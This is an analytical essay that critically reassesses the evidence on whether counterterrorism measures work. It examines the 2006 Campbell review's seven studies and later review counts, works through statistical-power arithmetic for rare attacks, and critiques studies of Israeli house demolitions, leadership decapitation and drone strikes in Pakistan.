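Even a correct total would count every event equally. If a group replaces six hijackings with six threatening telephone calls, the total stays the same but the public is much better off. If it replaces them with six assassinations, and all the hijacked passengers would have been unharmed, the public is worse off. The detectors may have caused some of each. The increases that the review reports include events in which people died or were wounded, a category taken from Enders and Sandler's 2000 paper. According to a US National Science Foundation (NSF) account of his research, Sandler similarly concluded that attackers who bypassed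 fortified buildings and targeted people instead may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

Evaluators cannot determine statistically how many threats are as bad as one hijacking, but they can report deaths, injuries and hostages separately and let readers apply their own weights. Enders and Sandler partly did this in 2000 by separately counting events with deaths, events with wounded people and events with neither, though they still counted an event with one death the same as one with two hundred.

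### Embassies, sentences and UN resolutions

The average effect of protecting embassies and diplomats was −0.45 events, with an interval from −2.17 to 1.27. The studies could not detect an effect, but this does not show that protection doesn't work. If the period is a quarter, the data are compatible with anything from almost nine fewer events a year to five more, and a foreign ministry would care about either change. To show that protection has no effect worth caring about, a study would need an interval narrow enough to include only trivial effects.

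Another problem with the embassy figure is that most of the findings behind it concern hijackings, threats, bombings, deaths or hostage-taking in general. Stronger embassy walls are unlikely to change the number of hijackings, unless they displace attackers to other targets. The average could therefore be near zero even if the walls stopped many attacks on embassies. Lum and colleagues say that fortification does not appear to reduce attacks "on these targets", but hardly any of the outcomes they list are specifically attacks on embassies.

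The result on punishment needs the same caution. Lum and colleagues report, from Landes alone, that harsher punishment had no statistically discernible effect on hijackings, and they add that this does not mean it fails to work. But Landes lists longer sentences among the factors associated with significantly fewer hijackings. Lum and colleagues took their figures from the version of his model that includes foreign hijackings. He says this version gave much the same results as the others, except for the result on the chance of going to prison once caught. They may have treated that chance as a measure of severity, which would explain the discrepancy, though they don't say so. In any case, Landes's paper is poor support for the view that longer sentences make no difference.

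Enders, Sandler and Cauley found that United Nations agreements had no discernible impact on terrorism. The review lists one favourable finding, for a resolution against hijacking combined with metal detectors. The resolution without the detectors showed no effect, so the simplest explanation is that the detectors caused the favourable result.

The figure for political change, +6.16, is of little use to a government. It combines Barros's result for Spain under the Socialists, whom he regarded as taking a harder line on ETA, with Enders and Sandler's result for the end of the Cold War. Neither is a programme that a ministry could adopt. Barros also had at most 33 annual observations, from 1968 to 2000, and much else changed when the governing party did.

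### The raid on Libya

In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya over its part in the bombing of La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque. In their review, Lum and colleagues put the average short-run effect at 15.33 additional events, with an interval from 3.46 to 27.2. They describe this as the effect of the raid on Libya, but the same group of findings includes one on Israeli reprisals, and they don't make clear whether the average includes it.

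Most of the increase came from threats, minor bombings and incidents in which nobody was hurt. The raid had less effect on hijackings, hostage-taking and attacks that killed or wounded people. This pattern could reflect a burst of anger among people without much organisation, who could make threats immediately but would need months to prepare a hijacking. It could also reflect a change in reporting. If newspapers paid more attention to threats against Americans after the raid, a chronology compiled from news reports would show more threats even if the actual number had not risen.

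In a second paper, which examined four policies, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) also found that the raid temporarily increased attacks on American and British targets. Enders and Sandler found no noticeable long-term effect, whereas Prunckun and Mohr's weaker study suggested long-term deterrence.

A brief rise in attacks may mean that the raid provoked attacks that would not otherwise have happened, or that groups carried out planned attacks early. In the second case, a later lull would offset the surge, leaving the total over several years about the same. A simple pulse variable would miss this lull because its effect fades to zero but never becomes negative.

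Governments also tend to retaliate when terrorism is already getting worse. If a campaign against American targets was building up in early 1986, some of the attacks that followed the raid would have happened without it. The model accounts for this only through earlier attacks. Because there was only one raid, averaging results across papers cannot separate its effect from those of other events that spring. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that the raid immediately reduced attacks, but much weaker for estimating how many attacks it caused.

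### Eighty-six findings from seven papers

The review's 86 findings draw on a narrow body of evidence. Its charts label 56 of them, and most of the rest are long-run versions of the same results. Of the 56 labelled findings, 50 come from four papers that Enders, Sandler, Cauley and Im wrote in various combinations, including all 19 on embassies and diplomats and 15 of the 16 on airport screening. Five of the seven papers rely on Edward Mickolus's chronologies of international terrorism, and only Landes and Barros used other data.

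The overlap makes the intervals too narrow. When an analyst averages four independent estimates of equal precision, the interval shrinks by half because their errors tend to offset one another. If all four are the same estimate from the same data, averaging adds no information, but the formula still halves the interval. Papers that measure the 1973 drop in hijackings with largely the same list of incidents are much closer to copies than to independent tests. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are not all independent.

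The seven papers also count events over different periods. Five count them by quarter, Cauley and Im by month, and Barros by year. One fewer attack a month is the same as three fewer a quarter or twelve fewer a year, but the reviewers averaged the numbers without converting them to a common period. This also distorts the weights, because an estimate in attacks per month is smaller than the same estimate in attacks per quarter, so it tends to have a smaller standard error and get more weight.

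The last row of the table, +0.30 for all findings, is the least informative. The reviewers tested whether the findings could all be estimates of one underlying effect. The test statistic should have been about 59 if they were, but it was 840, so the effects differ far more than chance would explain. The average also depends heavily on the method. It is 2.81 without weights and with the findings that lack a standard error included. For political change, the interval includes zero under one standard averaging method but not under another. Lum and colleagues warn repeatedly that their averages are "for illustrative purposes only", so +0.30 is not proof that counterterrorism doesn't work.

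Their search also seems to have missed at least one suitable paper. The second 1990 paper by Enders, Sandler and Cauley uses the same method but is not even among the 21 studies that passed the review's first test. Including it would have brought the total to eight but added almost no new evidence, because it has the same authors and tests largely the same events. A study with different data would be more useful. The fall in hijackings after 1973 appears in both the aviation authority's records and Mickolus's chronologies. But the whole case for displacement depends on a rise in other attacks, and the seven studies' only evidence of that rise comes from Mickolus's data.

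## What reviews since 2006 have counted

Since Lum and colleagues stopped searching in December 2004, other teams have counted between zero and 70 studies. These counts are not a reliable guide to any trend over time, because each team chose which measures, outcomes and designs to accept, and such choices can change a count more than a decade of new research does. Under looser rules, the 2006 review would have counted 10 or 21 studies instead of seven from the same documents.

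### One study in two reviews

Several of the later counts come from a programme that the Campbell Collaboration runs with the interior ministries of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* (Neyroud, Aziz and Kubicek, 2024) describes six of its reviews and a map. Three of the reviews cover what makes people turn to extremism, such as mental illness or family conflict, so they don't count tests of any programme.

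In 2020 Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues reviewed police programmes that try to reduce violent extremism by strengthening ties within a community. Of the 2,273 potential studies they found, one met their criteria. A year later they reviewed partnerships between the police and other agencies, and the only study they found of the effect on radicalisation was the same one. In it, Williams, Horgan and Evans (2016) evaluated WORDE, a Muslim-led American programme that held town hall meetings, built a network for referring people at risk and organised community activities. The evaluation relied on what participants reported about themselves.

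Mazerolle and colleagues found more studies on easier questions. Four tested whether partnerships improved collaboration between agencies, and 26 examined what helps or hinders a partnership in practice.

In case management, staff assess a person at risk of violent extremism, plan support for that person and follow the case until it closes. For *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024) searched for studies in seven languages. To judge whether case management works, they accepted only experiments and stronger quasi-experiments, and they found none. They did find 47 studies of how agencies carry it out, for instance how staff use risk assessments or share information.

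Reviewers call a review with no eligible studies "empty". Neyroud and colleagues write that the programme's planners worried about getting too many empty reviews, "like" that of Lum and colleagues, but that 2006 review was not empty, since it included seven studies. The case management review, published about six weeks after Neyroud and colleagues' article, found no eligible studies of effectiveness.

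### Seventy studies of police, courts and prisons

*Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism* (Sydes, Hine and colleagues, 2023) contains a much larger number of evaluations, 68. It is an evidence and gap map of what police, courts, prisons and probation services do to prevent terrorism or radicalisation, and it covers studies from January 2002 to December 2021. From 63,763 unique records, the map includes 70 studies: 16 randomised experiments, 52 quasi-experiments and the two systematic reviews by Mazerolle and colleagues.

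Neyroud and colleagues give different figures for the same map, 67 studies from nearly 70,000 records. They wrote after the map was published but may have worked from an earlier draft, so the map's own figures are preferable.

Looser design standards don't explain the increase from seven studies to 68. Sydes and colleagues accepted comparisons with an untreated group, regressions with statistical controls and long interrupted time series, similar to what Lum and colleagues accepted. But they were less strict about outcomes and admitted a study whatever it measured. Eighteen of the studies measured how well investigations went, for example whether an interviewer could detect deception. Sixteen measured something about an organisation, such as whether police departments had adopted homeland security initiatives. Only 20 used an outcome in the map's terrorism category, and 14 of those counted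 terrorist incidents.

Even the category of 20 is generous, since two of its studies measured whether citizens were willing to report terrorism. These are probably the two randomised experiments among the 20, because researchers can randomise what citizens read far more easily than which towns get protection from bombings.

Five studies measured extremism or radicalisation. That helps explain why the same programme produced a map of 70 studies but two reviews that had one study on radicalisation between them. Mazerolle and colleagues looked for effects on extremist attitudes or behaviour, which hardly any evaluations of police work measure.

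The map is broad in its outcomes but narrow in its measures. Sydes and colleagues left out the armed forces, intelligence services and security departments, unless they worked with police, courts or prisons. They also left out studies of what happened to attacks after a new law, because police and courts don't pass laws. Most of what the seven studies tested, including metal detectors, embassy walls and the raid on Libya, would not have qualified. (They excluded the 2006 review itself on the ground that none of its studies fell within their dates. Barros's paper on ETA appeared in 2003, so this is not quite right, but a change of governing party isn't a criminal justice measure either.)

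Within those limits, the coverage is uneven. Fifty-eight of the 70 studies concern policing, and none concerns probation or other supervision outside prison. Thirty-six come from North America, four from the Middle East, North Africa and South and Central Asia combined, and none from sub-Saharan Africa. English search terms may explain part of that gap. Sydes and colleagues also warn that an empty cell means strong evaluations are lacking, even though many programmes may exist. For instance, they know of several prison deradicalisation schemes with few participants and sensitive data.

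Some eligible studies are probably missing from the map. The reviewers let software rank the records by likely relevance and stopped soon after it estimated that they had seen 95% of the relevant ones, which left 27,851 records unread. They also could not obtain or translate 271 documents. About 1% of the documents that passed the first screening ended up in the map. If the same share of those 271 was eligible, about three of them belonged in it.

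Another 329 studies had numerical data and dealt with terrorism or radicalisation but were left out of the map because they failed on some other criterion, and 209 of these lacked an eligible design. That is about three such studies for every evaluation in the map, so researchers' choice of design now seems to be a bigger obstacle than it was in 2006, when 11 tests failed on design and ten passed. The comparison is loose, because some of the 209 may not have been meant to test a measure.

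### RAND's 48 evaluations

*Counterterrorism evaluation* (Bellasio, Hofman and colleagues, 2018) presents an inventory of 48 evaluations of counterterrorism and of preventing and countering violent extremism (P/CVE), in English, Dutch and German. RAND Europe, a non-profit research institute, compiled it for a Dutch research centre that had found the field "in its infancy" in 2010. The search covered evaluations since January 2013. Eleven of the 48 are older papers that experts recommended, so the inventory runs from 2009 to 2018 but is systematic only from 2013.

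They set no minimum standard of design. Thirteen of the 48 are purely process evaluations. The other 35 claim to assess outcomes, but 22 of them took a single measurement after the programme had started, which puts them at level 1 of the Scientific Methods Scale. Five more tracked participants or places over time without a comparison group. That leaves eight quasi-experiments. (Bellasio and colleagues write that 22 of all 48 evaluations used a single measurement. Their own list has 32, including the process evaluations.)

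The number comparable to the seven studies of 2006 is therefore eight, not 48, and even that count depends on how one scores an interrupted time series. Four of the eight compared the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one, and two matched treated cases with similar untreated ones. The other two used an interrupted time series, which Bellasio and colleagues place at level 2 of the Scientific Methods Scale. Lum and colleagues treated it as equivalent to level 3, and six of their seven studies use it, so at most one of the seven would reach level 3 under Bellasio and colleagues' scoring.

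The subject of evaluations has also changed. Six of the eight quasi-experiments evaluated P/CVE, and only two evaluated counterterrorism in the narrower sense, one of them a study of targeted killings. Of the 50 initiatives in the whole inventory, 28 were purely P/CVE, 17 combined P/CVE with counterterrorism, and five were purely counterterrorism, three of them military. Bellasio and colleagues suspect that evaluations have increased mainly for programmes that are easy to evaluate, such as courses and communication campaigns, and that attitudes to evaluation have changed little across the field.

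They think that evaluation "has gained traction", partly because they found more evaluations than earlier reviewers had. As they partly acknowledge, this is weak evidence because the earlier reviewers used different rules. The dates within their inventory are slightly better evidence. Of the 37 evaluations from 2013 or later, 17 appeared in 2016 or after, although the team began its work in December 2017 and could have found very little from 2018. They also cite a review by Feddes and Gallucci in which 88% of the publications on P/CVE from 1990 to mid-2014 appeared after 2008. But only 16 of the 135 publications in that review used primary data, so much of the growth was in writing about programmes rather than measuring their effects.

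None of the 48 evaluations was an economic one. Landes had estimated a cost per prevented hijacking in 1978.

### Statistics in terrorism journals

Journal articles offer another way to judge whether the field has become more rigorous. In *Research on Terrorism, 2007–2016*, Schuurman (2018) examined all 3,442 articles published in nine terrorism journals over those ten years. He excluded book reviews, editorials and similar pieces, which left 2,552. The share of these that used any statistics rose from 16.6% in 2007 to 28.0% in 2016.

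That 28% and the 3% of peer-reviewed articles that Lum and colleagues had classed as empirical measure different things, so they don't show a ninefold increase. Lum and colleagues judged articles from every kind of journal by their abstracts, while Schuurman examined the contents of articles from specialist journals. He found that most authors don't describe their methods in the abstract, so the 3% may well have been too low even for the articles Lum and colleagues covered.

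Earlier surveys by the psychologist Andrew Silke are a better baseline. According to Schuurman, Silke found that 15% to 29% of papers a year in the two leading terrorism journals of the late 1990s used statistics. In 2007 Silke put the share at 26%. Schuurman's average for the following decade is 22%, so the use of statistics appears to have fallen.

The fall is probably due to new journals. Seven of the nine did not exist before 2007, and most of those seven rarely print statistical work. Schuurman's percentages for the nine journals add up to 100, so they look like each journal's share of all the statistical articles, although Schuurman treats them as the share of each journal's own articles that use statistics. On that reading, the two older journals published 38% of everything and 51% of the statistical work. If all nine had the same mix of research articles and book reviews, about 29%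 of the older journals' research articles used statistics, which is at best a small improvement on Silke's 26%.

The number of articles using statistics grew because the journals published more articles overall. They published 143 items in 2007, so at most 24 of those can have used statistics, while the average over the decade was about 56 statistical articles a year.

Little of this was evaluation. Schuurman counted an article as statistical even if it only reported the ages of a group of terrorists. About 7% of the articles used inferential statistics, which an evaluator needs to separate an effect from chance. Only 0.6% reported an experiment, which is roughly 15 experiments in ten years on any question to do with terrorism. His survey covered nine journals, so it can miss good evaluations published elsewhere.

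### Finished reviews and plans for reviews

Many titles of Campbell reviews from 2024 onwards sound as if they report results but do not. The Collaboration first registers a title, then publishes a protocol, which contains no count of studies, and only later publishes the review.

*Campbell title registrations to date* (2024), a notice in the Collaboration's journal, lists seven titles on terrorism or extremism that editors accepted between 31 May and 22 August 2024. Six concern measures and one concerns risk factors among schoolchildren. Moving from title to protocol can be slow. Editors accepted the title on countering false information in June 2024, and its protocol, *Interventions Targeting Misinformation, Disinformation and Malinformation for Reducing and Countering Violent Extremism*, followed in June 2026.

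Two of the registered projects would cover some of the same subjects as the 2006 review. Salama, Wolfowicz and Hasisi registered a review of deterrence in the OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks* (Marchment, Clemmow and Gill, 2025) is a protocol for a map of research on measures that protect crowded places and other exposed targets. The map will include tests of effect, qualitative research on how such measures work, and studies of implementation and cost. Its total number of studies will therefore not be comparable with the 2006 review's seven, and neither is RAND's 48. The comparable figure will be the number of quantitative studies that counted attacks.

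In *Government‐Led Communication Campaigns for Reducing Violent Extremism*, Hassan, Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues (2025) plan to review national campaigns such as the French government's Stop Djihadisme. Their main outcome is a fall in violent behaviour, and their secondary outcomes are changes in attitudes or trust. They call the existing evidence "sparse and largely disjointed", so they presumably don't expect to find many studies of the main outcome.

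The number of reviews is a poor measure of the amount of evidence. The August 2025 protocol *Interventions to Prevent Cognitive and Behavioural Violent Radicalisation* lists four finished Campbell reviews of interventions against radicalisation. Two are the police reviews that both include the WORDE study, and a third is the case management review that found no test of effectiveness. The fourth, on messages that counter extremist narratives, included several studies, but Neyroud and colleagues report that too few good ones measured outcomes close to violence.

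### What has grown since 2006

| Review | Measures covered | Studies published | What a study needed | Studies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 Campbell review | Any measure against terrorism, apart from medical ones | Up to 2004 | About level 3 | 7 |
| 2020 police review, in Neyroud and colleagues | Police work to build community ties | Up to about 2019 | A robust comparison and an effect on extremism | 1 |
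| 2021 police review, in Neyroud and colleagues | Police partnerships with other agencies | Up to about 2020 | A robust comparison and an effect on radicalisation | 1 (the same study) |
| Bellasio and colleagues | Counterterrorism and P/CVE | Mostly 2013 to 2017 | Any evaluation | 48, of which 8 were quasi-experiments |
| Sydes and colleagues | Police, courts, prisons and probation | 2002 to 2021 | About level 3, with any outcome | 68 and 2 reviews; 14 counted incidents |
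| Lewis and colleagues | Case management | 2000 to 2022 | An experiment or a stronger quasi-experiment | 0 |

The rows cannot be added together because some studies appear in more than one. The WORDE evaluation is the only study in both police reviews and is almost certainly one of RAND's eight quasi-experiments. Parts of the table with similar rules can still be compared.

The clearest growth is in tests of police, court and prison measures against attacks. Of the seven studies in the 2006 review, only Landes's clearly dealt with criminal justice, through his estimates for capture, prison and length of sentence. Sydes and colleagues found 14 studies of a similar design standard that counted incidents. That is still fewer than one a year over twenty years, and their map covers about 40 kinds of measure. The reviewers did not grade the individual studies, so some of the 14 may be poor.

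Evaluations of programmes to prevent and counter violent extremism (P/CVE) have also increased, from none among the seven studies to six with a quasi-experimental design in RAND's inventory. Research on how agencies run their programmes has grown faster still, with 26 studies of police partnerships and 47 of case management.

These counts do not show how many rigorous evaluations there have been of protective security, the main subject of the seven studies. The map leaves out most such measures, and RAND's five purely counterterrorism initiatives were three military initiatives, one police programme and one package of legal, police and intelligence measures. There may be a dozen good evaluations of airport screening or embassy walls from the past twenty years that none of these teams was looking for. Until someone finishes a review of such measures, it is fairer to describe the number as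 unknown than as zero.

Researchers have been slow to follow up on the signs of displacement that the seven studies found. Of the studies in the map, 14 counted incidents, but only one measured whether terrorism had moved elsewhere. Four counted deaths, and none counted injuries.

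## How the frequency of attacks decides what can be tested

Few evaluations of counterterrorism measures use the number of attacks as an outcome, partly because attacks are too rare in many countries. An evaluator needs enough attacks to distinguish a measure's effect from chance, and in those countries that many attacks would take longer than a researcher's career to accumulate.

### How many attacks a test needs

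Suppose attacks follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently and at a steady average rate of $L$ a year. A government introduces a measure that halves the rate, and an evaluator counts attacks for $T$ years before it and $T$ years after. By convention, she accepts a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. She also wants the study's statistical power, its chance of detecting the halving if it is real, to be 80%.

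The expected counts are $LT$ before and $LT/2$ after. A Poisson count with average $m$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m}$, so counts with different averages are awkward to compare. Their square roots are easier to compare. Near $m$, a change of one in the count changes its square root by about $1/(2\sqrt{m})$, so the square root has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{m}/(2\sqrt{m}) = 1/2$, whatever $m$ is. The difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/4+1/4}$, or about 0.71.

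To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard deviations. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard deviations further out, which makes 2.80 in all. So the evaluator needs

$$\sqrt{LT}-\sqrt{LT/2} = 2.80 \times 0.71 \approx 1.98$$

The left side equals $0.293\sqrt{LT}$, so $\sqrt{LT}$ has to be about 6.76 and $LT$ about 45.7. She needs about 46 attacks before the measure and can expect about 23 after it. The periods before and after the measure must each last about $45.7/L$ years.

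If the measure leaves a fraction $r$ of the attacks instead of half, the same steps give

$$LT = \frac{3.92}{(1-\sqrt{r})^2}$$

| Attacks a year without the measure | Time on each side to detect a fall of three quarters | To detect a halving | To detect a fall of one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 157 years | 457 years | 3,500 years |
| 2 | 8 years | 23 years | 176 years |
| 16 | 1 year | 3 years | 22 years |
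| 200 | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 21 months |

A long, stable history of attacks helps only up to a point. Even if the evaluator knew the earlier rate exactly, she would still need half as long afterwards, which is more than 11 years in a country with two attacks a year. Few countries have had a stable rate of terrorism for long enough for evaluators to know it exactly.

Evaluators could run a shorter study, but with two attacks a year and five years of data on each side of the measure, they would have about a one in four chance of detecting a halving. Studies that did detect it would also tend to exaggerate it. If there were ten attacks before the measure, the difference would be significant only if there were three or fewer after it, so any significant fall would be at least 70%.

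The formula also applies to P/CVE programmes, with people in place of years. If one person in 1,000 would turn violent without the programme, even a randomised trial needs about 45,700 people in each group to detect a halving of that rate. If the rate is one in 10,000, it needs about 457,000 in each group.

### Quiet decades and clustered attacks

A country with no attacks to count can still put an upper limit on its attack rate. If the true rate is $\lambda$ a year, the probability of ten years without an attack is $e^{-10\lambda}$. This equals 5% when $\lambda$ is about 0.3, so at the usual 95% confidence level, ten years without an attack rule out only rates above about one attack every three years. A country would need 30 years without an attack to show with the same confidence that its rate was no higher than one attack every ten years.

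The arithmetic so far assumes that attacks are independent, which understates the time needed if one cell carries out several attacks before the police catch it. If every cell carries out exactly three, about 15 cells account for 46 attacks, and the evaluator needs three times as many attacks for the same power. At two attacks a year, that takes 69 years on each side. More generally, the required time is proportional to the variance of the counts divided by their average, a ratio that is 1 for a Poisson process.

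Real counts can vary much more than this. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) lists the Palestinian suicide attackers who attacked or tried to attack Israeli targets during the second Palestinian uprising: 32 in 2001, then 59, 28, 15 and 13 in the next four years. The average is 29 and the variance about 340, so the ratio of variance to average is nearly 12. If the counts were Poisson, 19 months of data on each side of a policy change would be enough to detect a halving. With a ratio of 12, it would take around 18 years on each side. Five numbers are a poor basis for estimating a variance, and the counterterrorism measures themselves may have caused some of the variation. But a simple before-and-after comparison would clearly not work here. Israel resumed punitive house demolitions in October 2001, and the number of suicide attackers nearly doubled the next year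 and halved the year after, so an evaluator could make the policy look like a failure or a success by choosing when to end the comparison.

A better design can remove some of this variation, for instance by comparing places that went through the same bad year, but it can't make up for having too few attacks. If that is right, rigorous studies of attack counts should come from places with a lot of violence. Three of the best-known ones published since 2006 do, but they also show that frequent attacks solve only part of the problem.

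### House demolitions in the West Bank and Gaza

The Israeli army demolished or sealed 628 houses between October 2001 and 2005 because a suicide attacker or a suspected or convicted militant had lived there. Benmelech and colleagues call these demolitions punitive, to distinguish them from "precautionary" ones, in which the army cleared houses because of their location, for instance along the Egyptian border.

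They divided the Palestinian territories into 16 districts and the period from October 2000 to December 2005 into 63 months, which gives 1,008 district-months with 150 suicide attackers between them. Their basic model is

$$E[y_{it}] = \exp(\beta h_{i,t-1} + \lambda_i + \gamma_t)$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of attackers who came from district $i$ in month $t$ and $h_{i,t-1}$ is the number of punitive demolitions there in the previous month. The constant $\lambda_i$ allows for the fact that some districts are always more violent than others, and $\gamma_t$ allows for good and bad years. Fuller versions add economic conditions, curfews and Palestinian deaths.

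Without the constants, $\beta$ is positive, because violent districts have both more attackers and more demolitions. Benmelech and colleagues note that people sometimes cite this correlation as proof that demolitions backfire. With both constants, $\beta$ is −0.061, so each extra demolition is associated with about 6% fewer attackers from the district in the following month. An increase of one standard deviation, about two demolitions, is associated with 11.7% fewer. The effect fades over the next few months and doesn't extend to neighbouring districts.

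The effect is small in absolute terms. The average district produced 0.15 attackers a month, so at that rate it would take about 115 demolitions to prevent one attacker in the following month. The number would be lower in more violent districts, where the army demolished most of the houses. In later months the estimates drift back to zero without becoming clearly positive. If the attackers had only postponed their attacks, one would expect more of them two or three months later.

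The main threat to the estimate is other measures that the army used at the same time. Benmelech and colleagues had no data by district on arrests, roadblocks or the separation barrier. They dropped the cases in which the army demolished a house in direct retaliation within a month of an attack, because it was most likely to be using other measures there then, and the estimate hardly changed. They also found no sign that attacks in one month led to more demolitions in the next. Both checks help, but $\gamma_t$ is a constant for each year, so it doesn't remove changes within a year. If the army arrested hundreds of suspects across all districts in the middle of 2002 and also stepped up demolitions, the estimated effect of demolitions would include some of the effect of the arrests.

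The study would easily have met the 2006 threshold. It compares many places over time with statistical controls, a design close to level 4 on the Scientific Methods Scale.

Its second finding is much weaker. Benmelech and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation increase in precautionary demolitions raised the number of attackers by 48.7%, and conclude that selective punishment works while indiscriminate punishment backfires. But they had data on these demolitions only for 2004 and 2005, when there were 28 attackers in total, too few to support a general theory of repression. The result is also statistically significant only if they leave out Rafah, the district with the most demolitions, and group the data by district instead of by town or village.

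Neither result covers terrorism as a whole. Benmelech and colleagues studied suicide attacks because they didn't know where most other attackers came from, and they point out that demolitions might increase other kinds of attacks. The study also can't settle whether a state may punish a family for what one member did, a practice that human rights organisations have repeatedly challenged before Israel's Supreme Court.

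### Failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders

Governments tend to go after a rebel leader when the war is already turning, so comparing campaigns in which a leader died with those in which none did could mislead in either direction. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) instead compared successful attempts to kill or capture a leader with failed ones, on the assumption that luck largely decides the outcome once an attempt is under way. In 1996, for example, Russian agents hid explosives in a car that was due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but his itinerary changed and he rode with another driver.

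He collected 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders, from 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Of these, 46 succeeded. In years with a successful attempt, the campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in years with only failed ones, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large, since in an average year about 9% of campaigns ended and the government won about 5%.

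The results for attacks are less clear. In the simplest model, the estimate is compatible with anything from half as many attacks after a success to three times as many. (Johnston describes this estimate as negative, but it is positive in his table. With a minus sign, the range would be a third as many to twice as many.) The range is this wide even though the campaigns averaged 16 attacks a year, so the roughly 100 campaign-years with an attempt should contain about 1,600 attacks, far more than the 46 in the formula. The likely reason is that campaigns differ enormously, so the counts vary far more than they would in a Poisson process. The estimate becomes 52% fewer attacks when Johnston allows for region and type of attempt, and 81% fewer when he also allows for the previous year's attacks. Both are statistically significant, but a result that depends so heavily on the controls is weak evidence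 about the size of the effect and not very strong evidence about its direction.

The design depends on chance determining which attempts to remove a leader succeed. Johnston found that, in the year before the attempt, successes and failures were similar in national income, democracy, size of the armed forces and terrain. Only population differed much. But he has no measure of how good the government's informers were, and good informers help both to find a leader and to win a war. Causation may also run the other way, because an insurgency close to collapse may no longer be able to protect its leader from capture.

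The difference between successful and failed attempts could also arise because failed attempts do harm, for instance by killing bystanders and provoking revenge. To test this, Johnston matched years with an attempt to similar years without one. Successful attempts were still associated with a rise of 28 percentage points in the chance that the campaign ended, and failed ones made no detectable difference. This is evidence against that explanation, but he reports the check only for whether the campaign ended and whether the government won, not for attacks.

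This study would also have met the threshold. It has a comparison group and gives reasons to believe the groups are alike, which is more than level 3 requires.

### Drone strikes and the wind

The United States carried out 420 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016. A simple comparison of days with and without strikes can't show the strikes' effect if the CIA strikes when it expects an attack, because attacks will then follow strikes regardless of that effect. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because militants who are moving camp are easier to hit and probably too busy to carry out attacks that week.

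Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, therefore used wind as what economists call an instrument. Drones fly badly in strong gusts, so there should be fewer strikes on windy days, and gusts over the tribal areas have no obvious way to affect a bombing in Karachi except through the strikes. The effect of a strike can then be estimated by dividing the difference in attacks between calm and windy days by the difference in strikes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 0.15 strikes on an average calm day and 0.05 on a windy one, and 0.3 more attacks in the week after a calm day than in the week after a windy one. Dividing 0.3 extra attacks by 0.1 extra strikes gives an effect of three additional attacks per strike.

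An ordinary regression showed no relation between strikes and later attacks, but a regression using wind as an instrument for strikes showed that they increased attacks. The 2019 version attributes 16% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan during the period, and 2,964 deaths, to the strikes. *Gone with the wind* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2023), the published version, puts the share of attacks at up to 19%.

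The 2019 version reports that a strike causes more than four attacks per day in the following week, which looks wrong. Over seven days and 420 strikes, that would be nearly 12,000 attacks. If those were 16% of the total, Pakistan would have had more than 70,000 attacks, or 18 a day for eleven years. If the four attacks are instead the total for the week, Pakistan would have had around 10,500, or between two and three a day, which is far easier to believe.

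The bigger problem is that the instrument, wind, no longer predicts strikes once the model includes a constant for each year. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on “Gone with the Wind”*, reproduced all the published results, including a main estimate of 2.9 extra attacks from 3,997 days of data. The result held when they dropped the controls, changed the software and used an algorithm to choose the controls. But when they added the yearly constants, as Benmelech and colleagues had done, the first-stage F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, fell from 19 to 1. Economists conventionally ask for at least 10. The estimate became −3.7, with a 95% interval from about −14 to 6.

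The evaluator divides by the difference in strikes between calm and windy days, so if that difference is almost zero, the estimate can be anything. Although the original analysis covered thousands of days, it relied mostly on a comparison between eleven years, in which the less windy years had more strikes. Wind may be as random over a year as over a day, but eleven years is a small sample, and a great deal else changed between them. The United States carried out 11 strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to the end of 2007 and 38 in 2008 alone, and wind is unlikely to explain the increase.

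The study would still have qualified under the 2006 rules, because it uses a long daily series, statistical controls and a deliberate attempt to deal with selection. But the Scientific Methods Scale grades the kind of design, so a reader who knew only the grade could not know that the finding disappears when one reasonable control is added.

### Where the evaluations come from

The three studies fit the prediction that good evaluations of attack counts appear where attacks are frequent. One deals with about 30 suicide attackers a year in a small territory, one pools 90 insurgencies, and one covers a country with probably two or three attacks a day. Most of the older time-series studies also pooled attacks, by counting international incidents worldwide. But three well-known studies aren't a fair sample, so a broader survey is better evidence. Van Um and Pisoiu found that research on the effectiveness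 of counterterrorism concentrates on Israeli, British and American policies. Their longest British example is about Northern Ireland, and much of the work on American policy concerns drone strikes in places like Pakistan and Yemen.

Frequent attacks are clearly not enough for rigorous evaluation, though. The map by Sydes and colleagues has no study from sub-Saharan Africa, even though several countries there have suffered years of frequent attacks. Researchers also need funding and access to data. Benmelech and colleagues could work at the level of a single town because the Israeli Security Agency published reports on suicide attackers and B'Tselem, a human rights organisation, recorded each demolished house.

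### Van Um and Pisoiu's "illusion of knowledge"

More studies have not brought much agreement, which van Um and Pisoiu blame partly on differences in how researchers define success. In their main example, targeted killing, one writer judged American drones effective because they had killed an estimated 3,300 militants. Others judged them by the number of later attacks, civilian deaths, recruitment, al-Qaeda's propaganda output, or relations between the United States and Pakistan. All of them could be right about their own measure and still disagree about whether the policy works. Some researchers also treat human rights violations as a regrettable side effect, while others see them as a direct sign of failure because they expect abuses to produce recruits.

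Van Um and Pisoiu propose separating output, outcome and impact. If a government wants to cut off a terrorist group's money, the output is a law that allows it to freeze bank accounts. The outcome is the money it freezes and, if all goes well, a poorer group. The impact is fewer attacks. An outcome evaluation that counts attacks therefore measures what they call impact. The distinction is useful because a count of dead militants is evidence only of an outcome. The group may replace them or gain recruits in response to the killings.

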